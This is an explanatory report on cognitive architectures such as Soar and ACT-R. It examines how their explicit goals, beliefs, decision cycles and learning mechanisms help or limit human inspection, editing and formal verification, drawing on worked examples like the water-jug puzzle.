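# Why cognitive architectures dropped out of AI safety thinking

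## What a cognitive architecture is and what it means to inspect one

A cognitive architecture is a computer program that supplies a fixed set of memories and processes for all of a mind's thinking, from recognising an object to planning a route. Researchers have written such programs since the 1970s to explain how people think or to build capable machines. Soar and ACT-R are the two oldest and most widely used. Both store their current goals and beliefs as explicit symbols, which programmers often give English names.

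Suppose an overseer, meaning anyone responsible for how a system behaves, wants to know a robot's current goal and how it represents the room it is in. If the robot runs on Soar, the overseer can halt the program and print the contents of one memory. If it runs on a neural network, the equivalent printout is a very long list of numbers. Only the Soar printout looks like an answer, and how good an answer it is depends on what the overseer needs from it.

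Working memory is the store of symbols that describes the present situation, including current goals and beliefs. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, breaks its contents in both programs into triples of a thing, a labelled relation and a value, as in "block 7, colour, red". Production rules are if-then rules that act on these entries when their conditions match what is in working memory. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, gives the example of a rule that proposes moving forward if the goal is to pick up an object and the robot sees the object, is lined up with it, is not yet close enough and has a clear path. In Soar, such a rule only proposes an operator, which is a candidate action or step of thought that other rules compare with its rivals and then apply.

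A learned model is a system, today usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from numbers set by training rather than rules written by people. The distinction between learned models and cognitive architectures is not sharp, since Soar and ACT-R also learn and attach numbers to their symbols.

An architecture has a fixed structure, but its contents can change. Langley, Laird and Rogers (2009), in *Cognitive architectures*, compare it to a building, whose foundation, roof and rooms stay put while the furniture, like an agent's beliefs and goals, comes and goes. So an overseer who knows Soar well knows where a goal would be, but not which goals a particular Soar robot has. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016), in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, similarly warn against confusing an architecture with the agents people build in it, which may have fewer abilities than the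 architecture offers or extra ones that it lacks.

People also use the term loosely. Kotseruba and Tsotsos estimated that there are around three hundred architectures and reviewed 84, which they sorted into symbolic, emergent (networks of simple neuron-like units) and hybrid. A purely emergent architecture has no list of named symbols to print, so any claim that cognitive architectures are easy to inspect can only apply to the symbolic ones and the hybrids that keep a symbolic part.

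### Soar, ACT-R and the Common Model

Soar comes out of artificial intelligence. Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1987), in *Soar*, trace it back to the Logic Theorist, a theorem-proving program from 1956, and date its first experimental version to mid-1982. The Soar project counts its use from 1983. The aim was and still is to build a general agent, a single program that can handle both routine jobs and open-ended problems and learn from all of them. ACT-R comes out of psychology. Ritter, Tehranchi and Oury (2019), in *ACT-R*, trace it back to HAM, a 1973 model of human memory. The psychologist John Anderson added production rules and numerical activations to HAM in his ACT theory of 1976, and the version named ACT-R followed in 1993. Its main purpose is to model human behaviour, so a good ACT-R model is slow where people are slow and makes the mistakes they make. One researcher gave it the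 knowledge needed to drive a simulated car and to dial a phone, then used the combination to predict how dialling harms driving. The two purposes overlap somewhat, since ACT-R has also controlled robots and Soar has also served as a model of human thinking.

In 2017 John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom described what the two programs had in common with a third, called Sigma. They first called this the Standard Model of the Mind, and it is now called the Common Model of Cognition. It has a central working memory, a procedural memory for skills, a declarative memory for facts, and modules for perception and movement. On each cycle the system selects a single step based on what is in working memory. Both long-term memories consist of symbols with numbers attached. *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (2025) counts sixteen further assumptions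 about how the parts work, and describes the model as deliberately incomplete because it includes only what researchers agree is necessary. The model still leaves out emotion and metacognition (a system's monitoring of its own thinking). Laird, Lebiere and colleagues would like to add metacognition, as they explain in *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (2025).

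For an overseer, the useful part of this agreement is the fixed layout. According to Laird, learning in Soar and ACT-R changes what the modules contain but cannot alter the modules or the connections between them, so the overseer doesn't have to locate working memory again after each round of learning.

### Two things an architecture is not

Writers on AI safety have argued about expert systems and logic-based AI more often than about Soar or ACT-R, and people can easily lump them all together as "symbolic AI".

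An expert system gives skilled answers in one narrow field. Langley and colleagues call cognitive architectures "in some ways" the antithesis of expert systems, because an architecture aims for breadth and for an account of the whole system. People confuse the two because production systems were the first and most common kind of architecture, and programmers used the same format for many expert systems, as Langley (2017) points out in *Progress and Challenges in Research on Cognitive Architectures*. An architecture can also use the knowledge in an expert system. R1 was an expert system of some 3,300 rules that worked out how to configure computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation, and Laird and colleagues report that about a quarter of what it did was rebuilt in Soar.

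A conventional rule-based system fires one matching rule at a time, and if no rule determines what to do next, it chooses arbitrarily or stops. Soar fires all matching rules in parallel and treats each as a suggestion about which operator to choose. When the suggestions are missing or contradictory, Soar sets up a subgoal in working memory, where a person can see it.

Logic-based AI writes knowledge as sentences in a formal logic and draws conclusions by proving them from those sentences. A production rule in Soar is closer to an instruction than to a sentence that could be true or false, because it changes memory when it fires. Theorem proving was one small demonstration among the dozens of tasks the Soar team had tried by 1987, on a par with the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. With a few exceptions, the architecture handles entries by their form, regardless of their meaning, so nothing in it prevents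 an agent from holding contradictory beliefs. An overseer who finds a belief in Soar's working memory has found information the agent is using, but that belief may well be false. Arguments about brittle expert rules, or about what a proof can guarantee, therefore need checking before anyone applies them to Soar.

### What counts as a goal or a belief

In this report, "goal" and "belief" describe the functions of states inside a system, and neither word implies consciousness or feeling. A goal is a state that steers the system towards actions that would bring about a particular outcome. A belief is a state that the system relies on as its record of how things are when it selects an action. A chess program can therefore have checkmate as its goal whether or not it experiences anything.

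The field itself thinks about meaning in much the same way. On Laird's account, what an entry in working memory means depends on how the agent derived it from perception, how it connects to other entries, and how the agent reasons and acts with it, not on the entry's name. For example, Laird and colleagues print a piece of working memory from a run of the 1987 version of Soar on the eight puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three frame. One line opens with the word "goal", followed by an identifier and a pointer to the arrangement of tiles that the program should reach. The opening word is a class name, which they explain only helps the program match rules faster and plays no semantic role in Soar. The entry is a goal because the search for moves stops once the board matches that arrangement, and because rules can favour moves that bring the board nearer to it.

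Defining goals and beliefs by what they do also lets us compare neural networks fairly with Soar. For either system, we can ask whether some internal state plays that role and whether anyone can find it. If a goal had to be a labeled symbol, learned models would be ruled out by definition, without any investigation.

### Five tests of inspectability

"Can you inspect it?" combines several questions that have different answers. Five are worth separating, and the examples use a robot that fetches blocks.

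- Readable: a person can find the state and tell what it stands for. An engineer prints working memory, sees the entry "close-enough-for-pickup" beside a block, and knows what it means.
- Operative: the state drives behaviour. When "close-enough-for-pickup" appears, the robot stops moving forward, and when the entry goes away it starts again.
- Complete: nothing that matters to the choice lies outside what the overseer reads. The robot fails this test if it prefers the left-hand corridor because of a number left over from past rewards, and working memory contains no trace of that number.
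- Durable: the state stays readable and operative as the system learns. The robot fails if it used to set up a visible subgoal to choose between corridors and, after practice, turns left without one.
- Editable: an overseer can change the state and get the intended change in behaviour. Someone replaces "red" with "blue" in the goal, and the robot brings the blue block.

A system can pass any one of these and fail another. The easiest two to separate are being readable and driving behaviour. For example, a programmer can leave a readable entry called "be-careful" in working memory that has no effect because no rule ever tests it.

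One weakness of the real architectures is that their readable symbols don't fully explain their behavior. Both also keep numbers about those symbols, such as how recently and how often the system has used a fact, or how well a rule has worked. These numbers influence which memory the system retrieves and which action it chooses. Laird describes a "wall" between the two kinds of information, because the numbers never appear in working memory and the agent's own rules can neither test nor directly change them. ACT-R also adds random noise to the score of each competing rule. An engineer with the right tools can print the numbers, but a score of 4.2 on a rule shows only that the rule worked before, not why. An overseer reading that score is in roughly the same position as someone inspecting a very small learned model.

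Soar and ACT-R both learn by cutting out steps, which makes durability a problem. Soar uses chunking, which turns the result of a piece of problem solving into a new rule. (ACT-R researchers use "chunk" to mean a unit of memory.) When a similar situation comes up again, the new rule supplies the answer at once, and the subgoal that an overseer could have watched the first time never arises. ACT-R merges pairs of rules that fire one after the other and can drop a memory retrieval in the process, though the merged rule takes over only after many repetitions. In both systems, the result of learning is another readable if-then rule, but the intermediate reasoning is lost.

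The architectures start with an advantage in editing. Laird defines an element of memory as a structure that can be "independently tested, created, or deleted", which few engineers would say of a single number in a neural network. Even so, an edit may not reach everything that depended on the old value. When an entry is removed, Soar automatically withdraws the conclusions that a rule derived from it, but not the changes that an operator has already made to memory. Changes based on a mistaken belief can therefore remain after the belief is corrected.

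### Oversight leverage

A system that scores well on the five tests gives its overseer oversight leverage, which is whatever the overseer can learn, predict or change because of the way the system is built. Reading a robot's goal before it moves counts as leverage, provided the goal is operative. Giving the robot a hundred errands and watching the results doesn't count, because that works equally well on Soar and on a neural network. A system can offer plenty of leverage and still be unsafe, as a robot with a plainly written harmful goal would.

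Learning something about a system does not guarantee being able to predict its behavior or change it. A patient person could read any one of R1's 3,300 rules, but most people could read them all and still not know what the rules would do in combination. In *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition*, Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues (2026) start from this difficulty, arguing that inspection by experts does not always scale and misses subtle faults. They propose model checking, which automatically searches all reachable states of a formal model for violations of a stated property, such as "the program always finishes its task". This would make it possible to predict something about every possible run, not only the runs somebody watched.

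So far it is mostly a prospect. They took three small tasks (an agent that eats before it drinks, a memory test and a water-jug puzzle), built each in both Soar and ACT-R, and translated the results by hand into a form that a model checker accepts. They did not run the automatic verification, and they found the hand translation tedious and prone to error. To keep the translation manageable, they left out the randomness in ACT-R's memory retrieval, ACT-R's learning of rule scores, and Soar's chunking. These are much the same mechanisms that make completeness and durability hard, so a proof about the simplified model would not yet cover the agent that learns.

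## How Soar and ACT-R hold goals and beliefs

Soar and ACT-R both run in short cycles, and each cycle produces one deliberate step. Goals and beliefs affect behaviour only by influencing which step comes next. Following a few decisions from start to finish is the easiest way to see where each program keeps its goals and beliefs, and what else affects the choice.

### Soar's decision cycle

Each cycle has five phases, according to the Soar project's reference work, *The Soar User's Manual* by Laird, Congdon and colleagues.

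1. Input: Soar adds new data from the sensors to working memory.
2. Proposal: every rule whose conditions match working memory fires. Some rules elaborate the state, which means adding conclusions that follow from what is already there. Others propose operators or compare the operators that are on offer.
3. Decision: a fixed procedure selects one operator, if it can.
4. Application: rules that match the selected operator fire and carry it out by changing working memory.
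5. Output: Soar sends any commands to the outside world, for example to a robot's motors.

In Soar's proposal phase, rules fire in waves because one rule's conclusion can satisfy another's conditions. The phase ends only when no more rules match, so every rule that applies to the situation has fired before Soar selects an operator.

Rules compare operators by creating preferences, which are short statements such as "O1 is better than O2" or "reject O3". The decision procedure goes through them in a fixed order. If a rule marks one operator as required, Soar selects it, unless another rule prohibits it. Otherwise Soar collects all the proposed operators, removes any that a rule prohibits or rejects, and then removes any that are worse than another candidate. If rules have marked some of the remaining operators "best", Soar keeps only those. It keeps operators marked "worst" only if there are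 no others. If several candidates are left and rules have marked them all as indifferent, Soar picks one, by default at random.

Soar considers direct comparisons before "best" markings, so if one rule marks A as best and another ranks B above A, Soar selects B. An overseer who saw only that A was marked best would predict the wrong action.

A person can use Soar's debugger to print the preferences. The agent's own rules can test which operators have been proposed, but most preferences are stored in a separate memory that the rules cannot access.

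### Where a Soar agent's goal is

Laird points out that Soar has no predefined structure for goals. Working memory is the natural place for one, and a programmer can describe the desired outcome there and write a general rule that compares it with the current state. Alternatively, the programmer can omit the description and write a rule that checks for one particular outcome.

The Soar manual's running example encodes its goal in a rule. The agent has to stack three blocks with A on top, B in the middle and C at the bottom, and a single rule halts the program once the tower is standing. Printing working memory halfway through would show where every block was and which move was under way, but not what the finished tower should look like. To learn that, someone would have to find the halting rule among the agent's other rules.

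An explicit goal is easier to read and to change. The Soar tutorial recommends explicit goals partly because a user can then set a new problem by changing an entry in working memory, perhaps through a sensor, without rewriting a rule. The manual adds that some goals are hard to describe explicitly.

### When Soar cannot choose

Sometimes the decision phase ends without a new operator, which the Soar literature calls an impasse. This can happen because no rule has proposed an operator, or because several operators remain and nothing distinguishes them (a tie). Preferences can also contradict each other, as when one rule ranks A above B and another ranks B above A, or when rules require two operators at once. In the remaining case, Soar has selected an operator but has no rule that can carry it out.

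Soar responds to any impasse by creating a substate, a new state in working memory whose goal is to resolve the impasse. The substate records the type of impasse, the operators involved and the state in which it arose. Soar then runs the same decision cycle inside the substate. If it reaches another impasse there, it creates another substate below the first, so a stack of subgoals can build up.

Programmers use this deliberately. Laird gives the example of a cleaning robot with an operator called "fetch". No rule carries out "fetch" directly, so selecting it causes an impasse. In the resulting substate, other rules propose smaller steps, such as finding the object, going to it and picking it up. Anyone who prints the stack while the robot drives across the room can see that it is going to an object and, one level up, that it is doing so to fetch it.

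Substates have no perception or motor buffers of their own. All contact with the outside world goes through the top state, where other rules can monitor it. This helps with oversight, but substates are short-lived. When the impasse ends, Soar deletes everything in the substate except its results. An impasse can also end because the world has changed. In one of the manual's examples, an agent is deciding which of two blocks to move when a child throws one out of the window. Soar then discards the deliberation because it is no longer relevant.

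### Two litres from two jugs

In one puzzle, there is a tap and two empty, unmarked jugs that hold 5 and 3 litres, and the goal is to have exactly 2 litres in the larger jug. The solution is to fill the larger jug, then pour from it into the smaller one until that is full. Soar's developers have used puzzles like this for decades. *Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models* (2024) takes its definition of the problem from a 1983 publication by Laird and Newell, in which a state is the current volume in each jug. The Soar tutorial teaches beginners with a version whose goal is one gallon in the smaller jug, and its rules would need only a different target to solve the puzzle above.

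At the start, working memory contains these entries. S1, J1 and the like are arbitrary identifiers.

```
S1   name       water-jug
S1   jug        J1
J1   volume     5
J1   contents   0
S1   jug        J2
J2   volume     3
J2   contents   0
S1   desired    D1
D1   jug        K1
K1   volume     5
K1   contents   2
```

The goal is in the last four lines, and the agent's beliefs about the jugs are above them. An observer can read both but can't tell from these lines what the agent will do.

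In the proposal phase, an elaboration rule subtracts each jug's contents from its volume and records the free space as "J1 empty 5" and "J2 empty 3". A second rule proposes filling any jug that has free space. It matches both jugs, so it proposes two operators, O1 to fill the 5-litre jug and O2 to fill the 3-litre jug. The rules for emptying and pouring do not match, because neither jug holds water yet. An observer can now read the agent's options as well.

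No rule has compared O1 with O2, so the decision phase ends in a tie and Soar creates a substate:

```
S2   impasse      tie
S2   item         O1
S2   item         O2
S2   superstate   S1
```

This tie is the most informative moment so far, because the observer can see that the agent has two candidates and no basis for choosing between them. The programmer could have avoided it by marking both operators as indifferent, but Soar would then have picked one at random, and the search could have taken a long time. In the tutorial's version, which can be solved in four steps, ten runs of random choice took 108 decisions on average, even with extra rules that discouraged undoing the previous step.

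To break the tie, the agent looks ahead. Soar's *Part V*, the tutorial chapter on planning and learning, describes general rules for this that come with the program. In S2, these rules propose an operator called "evaluate-operator" for each tied candidate. The order of evaluation matters little, so the rules mark these operators as indifferent. Suppose Soar starts with O1, which fills the 5-litre jug. No rule directly evaluates that move, so Soar opens another substate, S3. Rules copy the jugs into S3 and fill the copy of the 5-litre jug.

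S3 needs its own copies of the jugs. According to the tutorial, if S3 only pointed to the original jugs, the imagined filling would overwrite the agent's record of the actual ones, leaving the agent with a false belief about what they contain.

S3 now has 5 litres in one jug and none in the other, which is not the goal. Three operators are possible from there: fill the small jug, empty the large one, or pour the large into the small. They tie, so Soar opens S4 to compare them and S5 to try one out. Suppose it tries pouring first. The stack then looks like this:

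| State | What it represents | 5-litre jug | 3-litre jug |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | the actual jugs | 0 | 0 |
| S3 | after filling the large jug | 5 | 0 |
| S5 | after then pouring into the small jug | 2 | 3 |

S2 and S4 are missing from the table because they hold comparisons between operators and no jugs of their own. In S5, the goal-recognition rule finds a 5-litre jug holding 2 litres, as the goal requires, and adds an entry marking success. The observer can now read the whole plan before the agent has touched any water, but has to check which state each entry belongs to. "Contents 2" is a hypothesis in S5, but would be a belief about the actual jug in S1.

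Soar now records the success as an evaluation in S4, which gives pouring a "best" preference in S3. That breaks the lower tie, and S4 and S5 disappear. Soar then pours in S3 and reaches the goal there too. The resulting evaluation in S2 gives O1 a "best" preference in S1, which breaks the upper tie. S2 and S3 disappear, and Soar fills the actual 5-litre jug. Working memory now contains "J1 contents 5" and "J2 contents 0", but it no longer contains the reasons for the move.

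If Soar had tried O2 first, it would have continued searching from a full 3-litre jug. It could then have chosen a longer route, because finding one route to the goal can be enough to break a tie. An observer who understood every rule could not have predicted which operator Soar would try first.

The actual jugs now hold 5 and 0 litres, and the same three operators are possible as in S3. If learning is on, Soar has already built a rule that marks pouring as best, so it pours immediately. Otherwise the operators tie again, and Soar has to rediscover that pouring works. Pouring leaves 2 and 3 litres in the jugs, which solves the problem.

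### How chunking builds the rule

Soar built that rule when the look-ahead in S4 produced its result, the "best" preference for pouring. Chunking starts from such a result and works backwards. It takes the rule that created the result and looks at the entries that this rule had matched. Entries that belong to a state above the substate become conditions of the new rule. For entries that exist only inside the substate, it finds the rules that created them and repeats the process, until only entries from above are left. In outline, the chunk for the jug problem would be:

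- If the task is water-jug,
- and the goal is to have 2 litres in a 5-litre jug,
- and there is a 5-litre jug holding 5 litres and a 3-litre jug holding none,
- and there is a proposed operator that pours the first into the second,
- then mark that operator as best.

A similar chunk one level up marks filling the 5-litre jug as best at the start. The two chunks together remove both ties. If someone sets the same problem again, Soar fills and pours without creating a substate, so there is no search to watch. Any mistake in the original look-ahead carries over into the rule.

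How general a chunk is depends on the version of Soar. *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, the Soar manual's chapter on chunking, compares two versions on an agent that does subtraction. Soar 9.4 kept the exact digits, so one of its rules applied only when a column had 0 above 7 and the result was 3. The agent learned 1,263 such rules. Soar 9.6 records why each rule matched as well as what it matched, so it can replace many of the digits with variables and conditions such as "the upper digit is smaller than the lower one". With this version, the same agent learned eight rules. An overseer would have far fewer rules to review, although the example printed in the manual runs to more than thirty lines and is slow to read.

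Chunking is off by default. Even when it is on, Soar doesn't form chunks from substates where decisions depended on numeric preferences. Laird explains that the same reasoning might produce a different result next time. Soar has commands that show which rule firings a chunk came from, so an engineer who knows to look can recover much of the lost reasoning.

Episodic memory provides another record by storing a snapshot of the top state at the end of each decision. Laird suggests that an agent could use a sequence of these snapshots to reconstruct and debug what it did. In the jug problem, the snapshots would include 0 and 0, then 5 and 0, then 2 and 3, but not the look-ahead, because they leave out substates. An overseer relying on this log would have a complete account of what the agent did, but would have to work out why it filled the larger jug first.

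### ACT-R's buffers

ACT-R has much less information available at any one time than Soar. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) describes it as a set of modules, including ones for vision, hand control, declarative memory (the long-term store of facts) and tracking current goals. Each module has at least one buffer, a small area that other parts of the system can use, and each buffer holds a single chunk.

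In ACT-R, a chunk is a unit of memory, such as a record of a jug's volume and contents, while in Soar the word means a learned rule.

Rules in ACT-R can respond only to what is in the buffers. Anderson and colleagues compare this to the way people are aware of the object they are attending to rather than everything in view, and of the fact they have just remembered rather than everything they know. On each cycle, which represents about 50 milliseconds of human thought, the system finds the rules that match the buffers, fires one of them and updates the buffers.

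The limit of one rule at a time is a claim about people that psychologists can test. In a 1997 experiment, participants named the pitch of a tone aloud and pressed a key for the position of something on a screen. When done separately, the tone task took 445 milliseconds on average and the position task 279. When done together, they took 456 and 283, so doing both at once barely slowed either one. This result is consistent with a central bottleneck. An ACT-R model by Byrne and Anderson also predicted almost no interference, because recognising a tone takes longer than detecting a position, so the two tasks need a rule at different moments.

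An ACT-R model of the jug problem could begin like this, using the goal buffer and the "imaginal" buffer, which holds a working picture of the problem:

```
goal        task: water-jug   jug: 5-litre   wanted: 2
imaginal    large-jug: 0      small-jug: 0
retrieval   empty
```

An observer can read the goal and current beliefs in ACT-R at least as easily as in Soar, and there is less to read. The rules can respond only to these few chunks and the contents of the perceptual and motor buffers. According to Laird, the drawback is that an ACT-R model has to keep moving intermediate results into declarative memory and retrieving them later. An observer who sees a belief leave the buffers cannot be sure that the model will retrieve it when it is needed.

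The two programs differ most sharply when more than one action is possible. Suppose one rule fills the large jug, another fills the small one, and both match. ACT-R does not create a substate. It scores the two rules and fires the one with the higher score. Laird notes that ACT-R has no buffer that shows the status of this selection, so an observer reading the buffers can see which jug was filled but not that there was another option.

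### Activation and utility

ACT-R updates its scores as it runs. *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood* (2024) describes the two main ones. Each chunk in declarative memory has an activation, which reflects past use, and each rule has a utility, which reflects past rewards.

The part of activation that depends on past use is called base-level activation:

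B = ln(t₁^−d + t₂^−d + … + tₙ^−d)

Each t is the time in seconds since one use of the chunk, and d is the decay rate, which modellers usually set at 0.5. Suppose the system used a chunk 1, 4 and 9 seconds ago. With d = 0.5, each term is one divided by the square root of the time, so the sum is 1 + 0.5 + 0.333 = 1.833, and B = ln(1.833) = 0.61. After ten more seconds without use, the times are 11, 14 and 19, the sum falls to 0.80, and B falls to −0.23.

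The formula is based on the idea that people are likely to need a fact again if they have needed it often and recently. When a rule requests a fact, ACT-R starts with the formula's value for each chunk that fits the request. It adds a contribution from related chunks already in the buffers and some random noise, then retrieves the chunk with the highest total.

A chunk's activation reflects how much it has been used, not whether it is true. Suppose declarative memory contains two chunks about a key, one placing it in the drawer and the other on the shelf. If the system has been using the drawer chunk, it will probably retrieve that one, even if the key is now on the shelf. Both chunks are equally readable in a printout of declarative memory. Laird adds that ACT-R never deletes such chunks, but it will never retrieve one whose activation has fallen low enough. An overseer could therefore find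 a clear belief in memory that no longer influences behaviour.

Another retrieval mode blends all the chunks matching a request into a weighted average. The buffer can then hold a value that the agent never stored, so an overseer searching declarative memory for the source of that belief would not find it.

Utility follows a simple learning rule:

U_new = U + a(R − U)

U is the rule's current utility, a is the learning rate, and R is the reward minus the time in seconds between the rule's selection and the reward, as *Exchanging Conflict Resolution in an Adaptable Implementation of ACT-R* (2014) explains. If U = 5, R = 10 and a = 0.2, then U_new = 5 + 0.2 × (10 − 5) = 6. A second update with R = 10 would raise the utility to 6.8, and further updates with the same R would bring it closer to 10. If the utility started at 5 and a reward of 10 arrived two seconds after the rule was selected,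 R would be 8 and the new utility 5.6.

When a reward arrives, ACT-R updates the utility of every rule that has fired since the previous reward, whether or not the rule helped. A pointless rule that fires shortly before a success gains utility along with the useful ones, so a high utility is only weak evidence that a rule helped.

Earlier versions of ACT-R scored rules in a more informative way. *Understanding ACT-R* (2013) gives the older formula as V = pG − C, where p is the probability that the rule leads to the goal, G is the value of the goal and C is the expected cost in time. *Introduction to ACT R*, a set of teaching notes, shows that the system estimated p and C from simple counts. If a rule had eight successes, two failures and 60 seconds spent in total, p would be 0.8 and C would be 6, so for a goal worth 20, V would be 10. A person could look at those parts and see that the rule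 usually worked but was slow. The current formula keeps only a running average, so a fast, unreliable rule and a slow, reliable one can end up with the same score. The notes also say that no strong theory or evidence favours any particular learning scheme, which suggests that the numbers are a less settled part of ACT-R than the buffers and rules.

### Which of the two decides

How much an overseer can predict from the readable symbols depends on how each program combines them with its learned numbers.

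In ACT-R, a rule can fire only if its conditions match the buffers, however high its utility. Utility and noise usually determine which of the matching rules fires. For example, if the rule for filling the large jug has a utility of 6 and the rule for filling the small jug has a utility of 5.5, noise of −0.7 on the first and +0.1 on the second would bring the totals to 5.3 and 5.6. The model then fills the small jug, although an overseer who had read every symbol and utility would have predicted the large one.

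Symbols have more control over decisions in Soar than in ACT-R. Soar also learns numeric preferences, which estimate the future reward of an operator, but according to Laird they affect the choice only when the other preferences leave it open. He describes a robot that learns from reward how to approach an object quickly, while ordinary rules keep it from colliding with things from the first day. If a rule rejects an operator, Soar ignores its numeric preferences, however much reward the robot has collected for driving fast. ACT-R has no "reject" preference, so to rule out an action, a programmer has to write the conditions of its rule so that the rule never matches.

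Soar's long-term memory is closer to ACT-R's. Its semantic memory holds general facts, such as a robot's map of a building. A symbolic query limits which facts Soar can retrieve, and numerical activation helps pick among those that match. Laird's example is a query for the meaning of "bank", where recent talk of money favours the financial institution and being in a canoe favours the side of a river. So even a Soar agent whose every action follows from readable preferences may be acting on a belief that activation helped select.

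## The view that explicit goals and beliefs make a system easier to oversee

People who build agents for safety-critical jobs sometimes choose Soar because they expect to be able to check what they have built. In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) used it for an air-taxi copilot and described such architectures as a popular way of "producing intelligent behavior that is understandable to the program operator".

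Bickley and Torgler (2023) argue in *Cognitive architectures for artificial intelligence ethics* that when an AI system makes a wrong choice, people need to know how it reached that choice so that they can correct it and prevent a repeat. In their view, the explanation should include the machine's equivalents of motivations, attitudes and values. They think cognitive architectures can help because goal setting, planning, deliberation and action happen in separate parts, which makes it clearer which part went wrong and who is responsible for it. They also expect non-specialists to find such a system easier to follow.

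Laid out as premises, the case looks roughly like this:

1. The agent's goals and beliefs are data structures that a person can read and that the agent acts on.
2. A person can trace any decision to the rules that fired and the entries they matched.
3. A person can delete or change a rule without retraining anything.
4. A person can translate the whole agent into a formal model and have a computer check it against a specification, which is a formal statement of what the system must or must not do.

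On this view, the overseer of an agent with explicit goals and beliefs can learn, predict and change more about it than the overseer of a learned model that does the same job.

Researchers have built working examples for each premise. The conclusion also depends on the agent doing the same job as the learned model, and there is much less evidence for that.

### What explicit goals allow an overseer to ask

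The best argument for the first premise comes from outside Soar and ACT-R. Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and their colleagues work on belief-desire-intention agents, whose programmers write down beliefs, goals and plans explicitly. (An intention is a plan that the agent has committed to.) In *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (2013), Fisher, Dennis and Matt Webster propose verifying the agent's choices rather than their results. Nobody can prove that a robot will always bring about the right result, because its sensors may be wrong and events outside its control may interfere. But it might be possible to prove, for example, that a driverless car never picks a route that it believes leads to a collision when it believes a safe one is available, even though nobody could prove that it will never hit anyone.

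That property refers to what the car believes and what it chooses, so an engineer can check it only if beliefs and choices can be identified in the program. In a belief-desire-intention agent they can be, because its programming language has a construct for each. With a neural network, the engineer would first have to find the belief in the network.

The group built a model checker for these languages and applied it to agents that control unmanned aircraft, satellites flying in formation and convoys of vehicles. In *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues gave an unmanned aircraft's agent a ranking of ethical principles. They proved that if every available plan broke some principle, the agent would choose the least bad plan according to the ranking. The proof rules out one worrying kind of failure, in which the agent knowingly chooses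 a worse plan. It doesn't show that the ranking is good or that the agent is right about what each plan would do.

Explicit goals also let engineers compare what an agent is trying to do with what a human expert is trying to do. Scott Wallace, who had worked on this problem with Laird, described a method for this in *Behavior Bounding* (2009). It condenses examples of expert behaviour into a hierarchy of goals, subgoals and actions, then flags places where the agent's behaviour falls outside it. Two pilots might fly different paths for the same reason, and comparing only their flight paths would show a difference that doesn't matter. Wallace found that developers could identify and fix faults much more efficiently with this information than with standard debugging techniques. The method worked only for certain types of error, and someone has to specify what the expert was trying to do at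 each point, because human goals can't be inspected directly.

### Asking an agent why

W. Lewis Johnson's *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (1994) describes Debrief, an explanation system he built for simulated fighter pilots that ran on Soar. After a mission, a person could ask the pilot agent why it had made a decision. Debrief recalled the situation and replayed the decision in slightly different versions of it to find out which features had mattered and what the agent would have done in each version.

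Suppose the agent had broken off an attack. If it still broke off with a full tank of fuel, but continued when the enemy aircraft was further away, then distance was a reason and fuel was not. A list of the rules that fired would have been less helpful, because it would show every condition the rules had matched, including those that made no difference to the outcome.

Engineers can also rerun a neural network with altered inputs, so replaying depends little on Soar. But the symbols gave Debrief a ready-made set of meaningful features to vary and terms for reporting the answer. They also allowed Debrief to explain the agent's beliefs and its assessment of the situation, as well as its actions.

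Debrief is good evidence that a person can get more than a trace from a Soar agent. It also suggests that the second premise implies less than it seems to, because Johnson had to build a separate system to turn recorded decisions into reasons.

### Changing one rule

Two bugs in the air-taxi copilot show what editing such a system involves. Its throttle conditions covered values below 0.9 and above 0.9, but not 0.9 itself, so the throttle went above its maximum of 1.0. Adding an equals sign to one condition fixes this. The agent also never reset its "abort landing" entry after dealing with an aborted landing, and fixing that takes one more rule. Neither repair needs training data, and an engineer can say in advance which situations each will affect.

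Rules can also limit what an agent learns. A later version of the copilot, described in *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, 2025), uses reinforcement learning to learn when a pilot wants a warning that a position sensor may be wrong. It never warns about errors in the normal range and always warns about errors in the safety-critical range. Learning only affects the two levels in between, so a pilot who keeps dismissing minor alerts doesn't train the agent to stay silent about a serious error.

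Editing becomes harder once the agent has learned its own rules. If an engineer deletes a faulty rule from a Soar agent, any chunks that Soar has already built using that rule stay in memory and keep firing, so the engineer has to find those too.

### Checking ACT-R models

ACT-R modellers have their own reason to want proofs. They test psychological theories by comparing a model's behaviour with human data, so a programming error can lead them to reject a good theory or accept a bad one.

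Langenfeld, Westphal and colleagues (2018), in *But does it really do that?*, checked their own model of spatial reasoning. The model reads two statements, such as "a is to the left of b" and "c is to the right of b", builds a mental picture of the row, and judges whether a third statement fits. They translated the model's rules into logical formulae and used a solver to search for any run that went wrong within the first six steps. The solver proved that the model could not get stuck. It also found that the model stored the wrong picture for one of the sixteen combinations of statements. A rule had put the wrong variable in one position, probably through a copy-and-paste error.

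They had written that rule themselves and had not noticed the mistake. The ten rules that assemble the picture differ only in small details, so being able to read them did not help much, and repeated simulation would have been slow. The formal check took a fraction of a second. I think this is strong support for the fourth premise and a reason not to rely on the first one alone.

A year later, Langenfeld, Westphal and Podelski (2019), in *On Formal Verification of ACT-R Architectures and Models*, asked whether such checks could handle larger models. They represented ACT-R as a network of timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. Each rule and each chunk in declarative memory has its own automaton, and other automata represent modules such as declarative memory. The part that represents the architecture has to be built only once, but they still translated each model's rules by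 hand.

On a laptop, the model checker took 146 milliseconds to show that the spatial reasoning model, with about 40 rules, could not get stuck on any combination of two premises and a conclusion. An artificial model of addition with 1,000 rules took about 12 seconds. Another, with four rules, 1,000 stored facts and 999 counting steps, took just over four minutes. These larger models are very repetitive, so their times probably overstate the method's speed. But the spatial reasoning model came from real research, and its check was fast enough to run after every edit.

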